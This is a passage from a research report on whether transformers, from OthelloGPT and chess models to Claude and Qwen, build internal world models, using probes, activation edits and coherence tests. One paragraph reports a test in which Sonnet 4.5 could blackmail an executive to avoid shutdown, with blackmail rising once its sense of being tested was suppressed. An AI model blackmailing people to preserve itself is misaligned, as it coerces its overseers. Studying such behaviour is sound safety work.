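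A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour c, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

c = m × t

If the network stores m along one direction and t along another, a linear probe can read either but not their product, the disc's colour, because the direction that indicates a black disc on one turn indicates a white disc on the next. A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, which is probably what the original probes did. This coding also suits the task, because the network predicts moves for both sides and a move's legality depends on which discs are the mover's, whatever their colour.

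A linear probe is too simple to work out a game's captures from a list of moves, so the network must do most of that computation. Mitchell changed her mind about the evidence after this result, and says that she and some collaborators tried to disprove it and failed. The result also passes Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's test for a learned world model, because no equally simple function could compute whose disc is on a square directly from the list of moves, though one could compute whether the square is occupied.

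Separate probes for each square and each label give 64 × 3 = 192 directions, with no indication of how they are related. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for shared structure. Their probe has one vector r for each square, one vector f for each label, and a matrix B that it computes from the activations. It scores a combination of square s and label c as

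score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe reached 99% accuracy with just over half the parameters of the separate probes, and Lee and colleagues could recover the separate probes from it. When they plotted the square vectors, the rows and columns of the board were visible. This suggests that OthelloGPT stores a position as a set of squares with contents rather than as 192 unrelated facts.

### Editing the board

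To test whether OthelloGPT uses this board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues gave it the moves from part of a game. They left those moves unchanged but edited the network's activations from a middle layer onwards until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's N most likely predictions and counted the legal moves missing from them and the illegal moves among them.

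The experiment covered 1,000 cases with positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 with positions that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results by simply adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the residual stream.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, recolouring a disc, reachable positions | 2.68 | 0.12 |
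| Li and colleagues, recolouring a disc, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, recolouring a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable positions matter most, since the network cannot have memorised what to play in a position that never occurs.

The blog post *Large language models learn to represent the world* raises an objection that its author could not refute. In most positions, the legal moves reveal much of the board, so the board can be partly reconstructed from the activations of any network that can find the legal moves. If the probes reconstruct the board this way, editing the activations just changes the list of legal moves, and the predictions should be expected to change with it.

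I think this objection has some merit but is weaker than it looks. A legal move shows that the player can capture some line of discs, but not which line, so the list of legal moves doesn't settle the colours of many discs. A probe that gets over 99% of the squares right must be using more information than that list. The order of computation also counts against the objection, at least early in the game. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the whole board first became readable with the layer at which the move predictions first became correct. They found cases in which the correct moves came first only from about move 30.

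### Chess and the strength of the players

These results come from random games, but the same techniques had worked poorly on the Othello network trained on human play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this network had seen too few games. He trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from Lichess, an online chess site. The transformers read and predicted the game records one character at a time.

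The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. By the tenth turn, all 100 games that Karvonen sampled had reached move sequences that weren't in the training data, so the network wasn't replaying games from memory. Linear probes identified the contents of a square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% on a network with random weights.

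For the intervention, he picked a piece that the network was about to move and removed it from the activations, but not from the game record. Before the edit, only 40.5% of the larger network's moves were legal on a board missing that piece, mostly because the network still moved it. After the edit, 92% were legal. In one example, however, erasing a pawn also made the positions of the other pawns less distinct.

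Human players also differ in skill. Karvonen trained a probe to tell whether a player's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, was below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 69.3% of the time on a network with random weights, so the network's training accounts for only part of the probe's success. He then averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. The result was a direction for skill that he could add to the network's activations or subtract from them.

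In chess games that began with 20 random moves, the larger network won 16.7% of the time, and 43.2% with a skill vector added. From the normal starting position, adding a skill vector made little difference (69.6% to 72.3%), but subtracting one cut the win rate to 11.9%. Karvonen suggests that after a random opening the network predicts the moves of weak players, because the game looks like one between weak players. If so, the network could play better than it did, and its knowledge of chess affected its moves only through its estimate of who was playing. One would expect this from a network that models authors and characters, and the network also needs a model of the board.

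### Seven language models and an unclear 99%

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello experiment with seven language models, from GPT-2 to recent ones with 7 billion parameters. They trained each model both from scratch and from a version already trained on language. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Earlier training on language didn't generally help and sometimes hurt. With 200,000 games, for example, 21.2% of Flan-T5's predicted moves were illegal when it was trained from scratch, compared with 45% when it had already been trained on language.

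Yuan and Søgaard regard their results as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies provided. Their main claim is that all the models reach "up to 99% accuracy" in what they call unsupervised grounding, meaning that a model trained only on moves can identify the right positions on a board. The figure appears only in the abstract and the introduction, not in any of the paper's tables.

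Yuan and Søgaard measured how similar the models are to each other. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's on the same games, then computed the cosine similarity after mapping. The highest score was 97.2%, for Bart and Mistral on random games, but it does not measure how closely either model matches the true board. The versions compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves about a third of the time. Oddly, the similarity for this pair was lower, at 79.1%, when the researchers told the method which activations belonged together.

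The study supports the claim that many kinds of transformer can learn to make legal moves, and its plots suggest that they place neighbouring squares close together. The edits to OthelloGPT are stronger evidence that a model tracks the position.

### Many local rules

None of this explains how OthelloGPT works out the board. Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation of the discs captured on each move, but a transformer can't track a whole game by recolouring the captured discs one move at a time. That would take as many layers as there are moves, and OthelloGPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves.

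OthelloGPT seems to compute the board with a large collection of small rules rather than one compact procedure. That was the best guess of student researchers in a 2024 study, described by Mitchell, that traced some of these rules to individual neurons. One neuron roughly implements the rule that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 belong to the opponent. The rule doesn't depend on whose discs were on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other rules then have to outweigh it.

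Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rule-based neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how active the neuron is from at most four questions about the board. In one of the later layers, the trees predicted activity well (R² above 0.7) for 913 of 2,048 neurons. To test whether these neurons affect the model's predictions, they switched off the ones tied to one way of making a particular move legal, such as a certain diagonal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the probability of the move to under 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where the move was legal in that way, compared with 0.76% of cases where it was legal for a different reason.

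The tenfold difference shows that the rules do what the trees describe. But in more than nine cases out of ten, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability, so something else must also support it. Singh and colleagues say that their trees capture only part of the computation, and mention other work that found mechanisms for tracking captures across the whole board. The late-game cases in which the moves come before the board also suggest that the model uses several methods in parallel. As the board fills up, an empty square is increasingly likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Yet even in the endgame, editing the board changed the predictions as expected, with only 0.112 errors on average.

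A collection of fallible rules should also produce some errors. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that OthelloGPT gives to illegal moves, whereas earlier tests had checked only its top prediction. This probability grows over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. The result fits the local-rules account, though a single, slightly inaccurate procedure could produce the same pattern.

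A good enough set of local rules counts as a world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which requires only that a simple function can read the state of the board, regardless of how the network computed it. Mitchell also wants a world model to be abstract and easy to use. She compares OthelloGPT's rules to Ptolemy's epicycles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well through many special cases, and notes that the rules could not easily be adapted to a 10×10 board. Her point about generality is fair, although OthelloGPT would fail on the larger board in any case because it has no tokens for the extra squares.

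An ordinary Othello program also checks one line of discs at a time, but it applies the same rule everywhere, while OthelloGPT seems to have learned separate versions for different parts of the board. Its rules are still much more than a look-up table, because together they give the right moves in positions that cannot occur in any game. OthelloGPT also meets a weak version of LeCun's requirement, since one can add a legal move to the sequence and read the resulting board from the activations. But this evidence doesn't show that the network simulates moves in this way before it produces one. The evidence that OthelloGPT models the board is good, and stronger than the evidence that it models the rules of Othello.

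### From a closed game to human text

The most important difference between Othello and human text may be the amount of data about each situation. Yuan and Søgaard's models still made between 7.6% and 16.6% illegal moves after training on 2 million random games. They became nearly perfect only with more than 20 million games, all about one board with one set of rules. Human writing covers few subjects this thoroughly. Human games are also less varied than random ones, which may let a network predict moves from patterns that hold only in typical play. Cao and colleagues cite a finding that the network trained on championship games can treat the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it.

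Tracking the board also lowers the loss at nearly every step in Othello, because the legality of every move depends on the board, whereas a fact about the world may affect only a few words in a long document. A complete list of moves always determines the position, but a text rarely gives enough information to determine the events it describes.

A language model also has to fit everything it learns into one network, while OthelloGPT had 25 million weights for a single game, enough to use separate neurons for separate diagonals. It is unclear whether having less room per subject would force a network to find more general rules or leave it with only the simplest shortcuts.

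Researchers knew in advance which 64 facts to look for in OthelloGPT and could check every answer. Even so, the first linear probes failed because the labels were "black" and "white" instead of "mine" and "yours". With a model trained on human text, researchers have to guess both which facts it represents and how it encodes them, so a failed probe may only mean that they guessed wrong.

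## What has been found inside models trained on human text

Researchers looking for a world model in a language model trained on human text can start with facts that have definite answers. Andreas distinguishes between the world described by a model's training data, such as the location of Paris, and the situation described by its current input, such as who is holding the keys in a story. A model could be good at one and poor at the other.

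### Places, dates and people

Gurnee and Tegmark based their 2023 claim to have found "literal world models", the label that Marcus rejected, on linear probes. They gave place names to Llama 2, Meta's family of open models, and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same with dates for historical figures and works of art. The probes also worked on names they had not been trained on.

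The probe's success shows that one can decode a location from the model's activations, but not what the model stores. Suppose the activations for a small French town record only that it is in France. The probe can learn where France is from other French towns and then place this one within a few hundred kilometres, which is a small error on a world map. The result also doesn't show that the model uses coordinates when it writes about a place.

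Andreas describes a test of whether a fairly small model uses its internal encoding of facts about people. The model's vector for "Sundar Pichai" looked roughly like a sum of everything it had learned about him, including that he works for Google. The researchers subtracted the encoding of "works for Google" and added that of "works for Apple", and the model then wrote about Pichai at Apple. When they had only stated in the prompt that he worked for Apple, the model still went on to call him the CEO of Google. The edits were imprecise, however. The edited model described Pichai as a vice president at Apple, and an attempt to make the model place Vladimir Putin in Denmark had no effect.

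Andreas and his collaborators also tested whether the model itself retrieves such facts as simply as a probe does. They approximated the model's computation with a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. If the model gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet" by a linear step, one matrix for "plays the instrument" should also work for other musicians. This approach succeeded for the largest cities of countries and the comparative forms of adjectives. It failed for the CEOs of companies and the parents of famous people, although the models gave many of these facts correctly. A linear probe may therefore miss some of what a model has stored.

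### Keeping track of a situation

In earlier experiments, Andreas and his collaborators gave BART and T5, two language models from around 2019, descriptions of beakers of coloured liquid, followed by instructions to pour and mix the liquids. They also used text from adventure games in which a player opens doors and picks things up. They tested whether a linear probe could recover each object's final state, which the text often implied but didn't state.

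The probe got everything right for about 75% of the beakers and more than 95% of the objects in the games. For the beakers, that is only about 12 percentage points better than assuming that nothing ever changes, which gives 63%. This improvement seems to come from training, because probing a network with random weights was no better on the beakers than using no network at all. Accuracy was much lower when the probe had to get every object in a scene right.

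Most of the information the probe detected about a beaker's final contents was in the vectors for the words that mentioned that beaker, even in the opening description. In BART and T5, the vector for an early word can reflect words that come later. Most current language models process text only from left to right, so they would have to store the updated state at later words.

To test whether the models used this information, the researchers took two texts, one that left the first beaker empty and one that left the second beaker empty. They combined the first beaker's vectors from the first text with the second beaker's vectors from the second. Neither text had produced this combination, but the model's continuations usually fitted a world in which both beakers were empty. For example, it tended not to suggest stirring an empty beaker.

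This is causal evidence that the models represent the situation, though the representation may be modest. Andreas thinks the models probably keep, for each object, the latest text about it and what that text implies. This is closer to a set of notes than to a simulator. It would satisfy Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, but not LeCun's.

A model's training can also override the situation described in the prompt. Andreas describes a model that treated anyone called Anita as a nurse, regardless of the rest of the prompt. The probe still read "nurse" at her name after a long biography that suggested a different occupation. For people with other names, such as a Gordon who handles bankruptcy litigation, the probe read "attorney", and the model wrote that too. In such cases, the probe could help predict whether the model was about to contradict its input.

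### Finding what a model could put into words

A probe finds only what a researcher has thought to label. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, started from the model's vocabulary instead. Working at Anthropic on its own Claude models, they looked for the direction in the residual stream that makes a model more likely to produce a given token, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they computed an average Jacobian:

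J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the vector at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position t′, and E is an average over positions and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into token scores gives one direction per token. The averaging matters because a single prompt mixes a direction's consistent effect with effects specific to that prompt. In a question about legs, for example, activity along the "spider" direction also makes "eight" more likely, but across many contexts its most consistent effect is on the word "spider".

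The J-space is the set of vectors that can be made from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than 10% of the variance in the activations. The readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers and show the next token in the last few. In between, they often show something in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", its middle layers show "spider".

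Gurnee and colleagues then measured the activation along the "spider" and "ant" directions, swapped the two values, and left the rest of the vector unchanged. The answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps made the answer that fits the new concept the most likely one in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animal took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that Claude first identifies the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. If the "spider" direction already contained some of "8", the two swaps should have worked at the same depth.

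In another experiment, they built an ordinary probe for the unstated concept in each of 90 questions by averaging activations over prompts that implied it. They split the probe's direction into a part inside the J-space, which held 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping along the J-space part changed the answer in 61% of cases, compared with 28% for the remainder. The remainder's figure fell to 6% when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers. Most of what the probe had detected was therefore real information about the concept that did little to determine the answer.

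### One representation, several uses

If a concept is part of a shared model, different tasks should be able to use the same representation of it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, and made the same swap from France to China in the model's representations each time. The answers changed to China's capital, language and continent. This is a stronger test than decoding a latitude, because one edit has to produce several different correct answers.

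They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The intended answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Countries worked best and number words worst. Failures were most common where the original concept had been only weakly present in the J-space. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of them may not match the directions for the number tokens.

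Other tasks did not use the J-space even when the relevant concept was there. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model said the language was French when asked to name it, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to do so. "Spanish" could be decoded in all three tasks, so decoding alone could not have shown which tasks depended on it.

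Claude can continue a text that breaks its lines at a fixed width, which requires tracking the number of characters. During this task no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. Claude seems to represent line length in one form used only for breaking lines and, when asked for it, in another form that many tasks can use.

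Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at each position, except those for tokens Claude was about to write. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step to almost zero. Performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed, while performance on translation, analogies and summaries fell well below that of an unedited Haiku 4.5. The edit had much less effect on next-token prediction at most positions in ordinary documents. So a model can predict most text well without this shared format, and average training loss is a poor guide to whether a model has such a format.

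Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, through which the brain is theorised to make a small selection of information available to many specialised processes. This report is concerned with that availability, not with the comparison to consciousness. They also found the J-space in a base model, which means that training on text is enough to produce it.

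Anthropic developed both the method and the models, so outside tests are important. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the 2023 study of "mine" and "yours" in OthelloGPT, led one on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he calls the evidence for some kind of working memory overwhelming and says his team replicated the core claims. The team's experiments on translation between languages worked, but those on arithmetic and poetry failed, possibly because the team made mistakes or used a weaker model.

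The mixed result on multi-step questions matters most for the idea of a world model. In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. Nanda considered that a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might never identify France, and might instead combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to reach Paris. The timing of the swaps counts against this for Claude, but Qwen showed no such difference in timing. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy. Until someone repeats the test with harder ones, the evidence that models reason through an intermediate concept comes mainly from Claude.

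### Truth and belief

A false sentence can still be plausible text, and in Andreas's toy encyclopedia the network represented the beliefs of different types of author, not a single set of beliefs. A related problem is that a probe trained on true and false statements might pick out statements that are common rather than true, because true statements are mostly also what people usually write.

Probes can detect information that a model's answers leave out. Andreas reports that probes were somewhat more accurate than the answers on questions of fact. A model might encode that the singer Sting is not a police officer and still answer yes when asked if he is one. Probes and answers often disagreed, and sometimes the probe was uncertain while the model was confidently wrong, so a probe does not simply reveal what the model really believes.

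Some experiments on Claude separate what a text states from what the model treats as correct. Gurnee and colleagues forced Sonnet 4.5 to begin its reply with a factual error, such as a wrong capital city. Words like "false" and "despite" then appeared in the J-space of both the finished model and its base model. The finished model nearly always corrected the mistake or stopped writing. The same words appeared when the forced reply described a campaigner against high living costs choosing to raise food prices. That choice conflicts with what such a person would want, but it isn't factually false. The words therefore seem to mark conflicts with expectations, including factual errors.

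Claude Opus 4.5 also showed "fake", "fraud" and "injection" while reading fabricated search results, then ignored those results in its reply. This is only an observation, but a different experiment included an intervention. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers removed directions such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". The share of runs in which the model described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda cautions that the edit may work partly by stopping the model from writing those words, which then changes the rest of its reasoning.

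None of these experiments changes a character's beliefs while leaving the facts of the story unchanged. Such an edit would be the clearest test of whether a model represents the two separately. If it does, a character who hasn't seen the keys being moved should look in the wrong drawer, while the narrator should still know where the keys are.

### One model or many?

The country swaps are the best evidence here for a shared structure, and some evidence suggests that it extends across languages. When Sonnet 4.5 had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in its middle layers. Swapping "big" for the English "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Nanda notes that the vectors for a word and its translation may simply be similar, in which case an edit to one would also change the other.

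However, the J-space holds far too little to be a model of the world. While Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of them at a time, with one or two in any single layer. With a list of animals, it held nearly the whole category after a few words, including animals that hadn't come up yet, but a single colour word displaced most of them. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, suggest in the same commentary that the contents are best understood as a single "state of mind". The J-space seems to hold whatever is in focus, while most of the model's knowledge is elsewhere.

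It is also unclear how these contents fit together. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method yields an unordered collection of concepts. It can show "Janet", "Jack" and "top" without showing who has the top, which a model of the situation must represent. Andreas's probes test such relations, but only those that researchers list in advance. Nobody has yet shown how the two kinds of representation are connected.

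Editing one fact doesn't update the others that depend on it. Moving Pichai to Apple changes only the vector for his name, so the model would still name him if asked who runs Google. Andreas adds that methods that edit the weights could in principle make such changes consistent, but in practice don't seem to. Gurnee and colleagues also cite work by Bogdan and Lindsey, who found that models represent a person's traits in one format while discussing that person and in another after the text has moved on. Only the first format is available when someone asks about those traits directly.

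Ordinary next-token training may not do much to merge such fragments. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained small transformers to find routes through networks of 100 places. Two routes that have reached the same place and share a destination are in the same situation, so an ideal model could represent them identically. The average cosine similarity of their representations was 0.29 on random networks and 0.22 on street networks, where 1 means the same direction. Training the transformers to predict four tokens ahead raised these figures to 0.44 and 0.32. None of these transformers saw any human text, and two vectors can differ a lot and still share the part that matters. Still, the transformers learned the task with about 97% accuracy without bringing equivalent situations close together.

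The evidence fits many separate stores of facts and skills better than a single unified model. These stores share a common format, so the model can use some of their contents in many tasks. Sutskever's "representation of the process that produced the text" could describe this arrangement, unless it means one consistent picture from which every answer follows.

Even if each model is a patchwork, different models might contain similar pieces. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on similar representations because they all model the same reality. The Qwen replication gives this some support, since Qwen was trained independently and showed much of the same organisation as Claude. But the match was loose, with Claude's layers falling into three fairly distinct groups and Qwen's into four or five overlapping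 ones.

Similarity between models is also weak evidence that they represent the world correctly. Yuan and Søgaard's Othello models were highly similar but still made many illegal moves. Language models learn from much of the same web text, so they would probably resemble each other even where that text is wrong. A more informative comparison would use models whose training data have little in common and test whether the same edit has the same effect in both, since two models can arrange concepts similarly but use them differently.

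## Where the internal model is incoherent

A network can represent many facts about a world without combining them into one consistent picture. If it had such a picture, its predictions would be the same for any two histories that lead to the same state of that world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test that uses only a model's outputs. The test applies to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as board games and street maps.

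"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" aims to improve on a common test, which checks whether a model's most likely next move is legal. A variant of Connect-4 shows that this test is too easy. Two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that ignores the discs and gives every column a probability of 1/7 still makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A model that correctly identified every legal move in every state would have recovered the whole game, but a score of 99% on this test guarantees very little about what the model has recovered.

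### Compression and distinction

Suppose a taxi starts at crossing 1 on a street with five crossings, numbered 1 to 5 from west to east, and moves one crossing at a time in either direction. The routes "east, east, west" and "east, west, east" both end at crossing 2, so any continuation that is legal after one is legal after the other. A model that accepts "east, east" after only one of them makes a compression error, because it fails to treat the two routes as leading to the same state.

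A model makes a distinction error when it fails to tell different states apart. Crossings 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, east or west, so looking one move ahead can't distinguish them. Three moves east are legal from crossing 2, but from crossing 3 they run off the end of the street. The Myhill–Nerode theorem guarantees that for any two states that really differ, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not the other.

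To turn this into scores, take two histories s₁ and s₂ that lead to states q₁ and q₂. Let B be the set of continuations that are legal from q₁ but become illegal from q₂ at their last move. Let B′ be the model's version of this set, made up of continuations that it accepts after s₁ but rejects after s₂ at the last move. (A model "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%.) Then

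distinction recall = the share of B that the model accepts after s₁ but not after s₂

distinction precision = the share of B′ that is legal from q₁ but not from q₂

In the compression test, q₁ and q₂ are the same state, so B′ should be empty. The model scores 1 if B′ is empty and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of test are necessary, because a model that accepted every move everywhere would have perfect compression and a recall of zero.

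The compression score is strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route, and the model failed if it rejected any of them after the other. If rejections were independent, a model that accepted 97.7% of continuations after the second route would still fail on about half the pairs.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and generated routes on a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text consisted of a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "N" or "SW". One set used the shortest routes, another used the shortest routes after street lengths were randomly changed to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks. They trained a transformer from scratch on each set.

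All three models did well on the usual tests. Nearly every top prediction was a legal move, and a linear probe found the taxi's current intersection at least 91% of the time. The model trained on shortest routes gave the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. They scored much lower on the stricter tests. The researchers then added detours by replacing some of a model's moves with other legal moves chosen at random.

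| Training routes | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of moves replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

They also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk model. Their algorithm kept the real intersections, used real streets wherever a route was legal, and added a false street only when a route made an impossible move. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. To test whether a model with a good map and occasional errors could produce this result, they introduced random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan. They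 concluded that the transformers were very far from recovering the true street map.

### Inside the taxi models

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the activations of the random-walk model. For 99.6% of intersections, a simple readout identified the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. Other probes predicted the next intersection from the current activations and a move, and they were right for 89.2% of legal moves from held-out intersections.

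The model also used this map. In 200 test cases, the researchers edited the activations to put the taxi at a different intersection next to its destination. The model then chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they used random intersections. A separate set of activations encoded the direction of the destination. Without them, the model still made legal moves but rarely reached distant places.

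The reconstructed map looked so bad because the model sometimes confuses one intersection with another. It stores over 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap and activating one partly activates others. The signal for the true intersection is usually the strongest, but it weakens when the taxi has already made many moves and is still far from its destination, a combination that made up 5.4% of states in the test but only 0.1% in training. The signal for a wrong intersection can then be stronger, and the model makes a move that would be legal there. Strengthening the signal for the true intersection raised the share of routes without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

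This weakens the argument from the reconstructed maps. The comparison scattered errors at random, but the model's errors are concentrated on difficult trips, so the comparison could not rule out that the model has a good map and sometimes loses track of its position. The compression score has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes to the same place and could read the correct intersection after both routes every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test, where the errors began during the continuations. But reinforcing the true position raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69, so losing track of position may not be the whole explanation.

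The conclusion about the other two models is much better supported. Only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard in the model trained on shortest routes, and 17.1% in the one trained with traffic. These figures aren't comparable with the linear probe's 91%, which is an average over positions on test routes rather than a count of intersections. Judging the maps by the models' outputs alone would have been misleading, because one of these two models gave nearly perfect directions with a poor map, while the random-walk model produced absurd routes with a good one.

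Results also depend on the network's shape and the choice of test trips. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports good results on the same task with *next-latent prediction*, which trains a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. In that study, adding layers helped substantially, but widening them hardly helped. The study also changed the test trips so that a failure to plan a long route would not count as an error in the map.

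### Orbits without gravity

A good model of a world should also make it easier to learn new things about that world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with what they call an inductive bias probe. In the simplest version, they give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled histories. They then look at how it labels new histories, and repeat the procedure with 100 different labellings. If the model generalises by state, two histories that lead to the same state should always get the same label, and two that lead to different states should get the same label only by chance.

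Their main example comes from physics. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applied to other problems. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). But when they fine-tuned it on simple functions of the planets' masses, positions and velocities, it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

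Next, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They gave the model two known forces from each test system, so it didn't have to guess the masses. Then they ran a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. When a simple predictor had access to the true state, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

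The strange formulas describe the model's predictions and were not found inside the network. They show that the predictions did not follow any one simple law. That is still a clear failure, but the training did little to teach the model gravity. The simulation ignored the pull between planets and computed the orbits from Kepler's equation, so a network could predict every position by continuing an ellipse. The test was for a simulator with gravity, but a network that only continues ellipses is an orrery on Andreas's scale.

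Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how the model received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate token with a random initial vector, so neighbouring positions started out no more related than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the vectors captured the order of the coordinates only roughly (R² = 0.86), and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. The model therefore couldn't work out the distances it needed to determine the force.

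Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as continuous numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They report that a transformer with access to a long history then learned to fit ellipses, while one given only the most recent positions learned to represent forces. Transformers can evidently learn either model, but the researchers who imposed the restriction that produced Newton's version already knew that the next position depends only on the last two. A language model, by contrast, normally works with separate tokens and a long history.

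Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to networks trained on Othello. These tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same next moves, which suggests that next-token training biases networks towards whatever determines the next token. The random-walk taxi model shows a milder version of this. It can tell intersections apart, but it stores those with the same legal moves close together, which makes many of its errors harmless. Pretraining on Othello did help with natural questions about the board. After fine-tuning, the pretrained transformer was 95.6% accurate at identifying which colour had more discs, compared with 75.4% for one without that pretraining. Tests with random labels therefore probably understate how much of the board the network can use.

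### What researchers tested on large language models

The taxi and orbit models show that a network can predict the next token accurately and still have an incoherent internal model. They had between 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and each had learned from a single kind of data. There is less evidence on whether a large model trained on human text has the same problem.

Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but its compression score was only 0.21. When two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it often treated a further statement as possible after one set but not the other. The best compression score reported is 0.53, for a version of Qwen 1.5, although Vafa and colleagues write in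 the text that no model exceeded 40%.

A pair failed if the answers differed on any of five further statements, so a few slips in reasoning would lower the score a lot. If disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would correspond to agreement on about 73% of statements, which is less dramatic but still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

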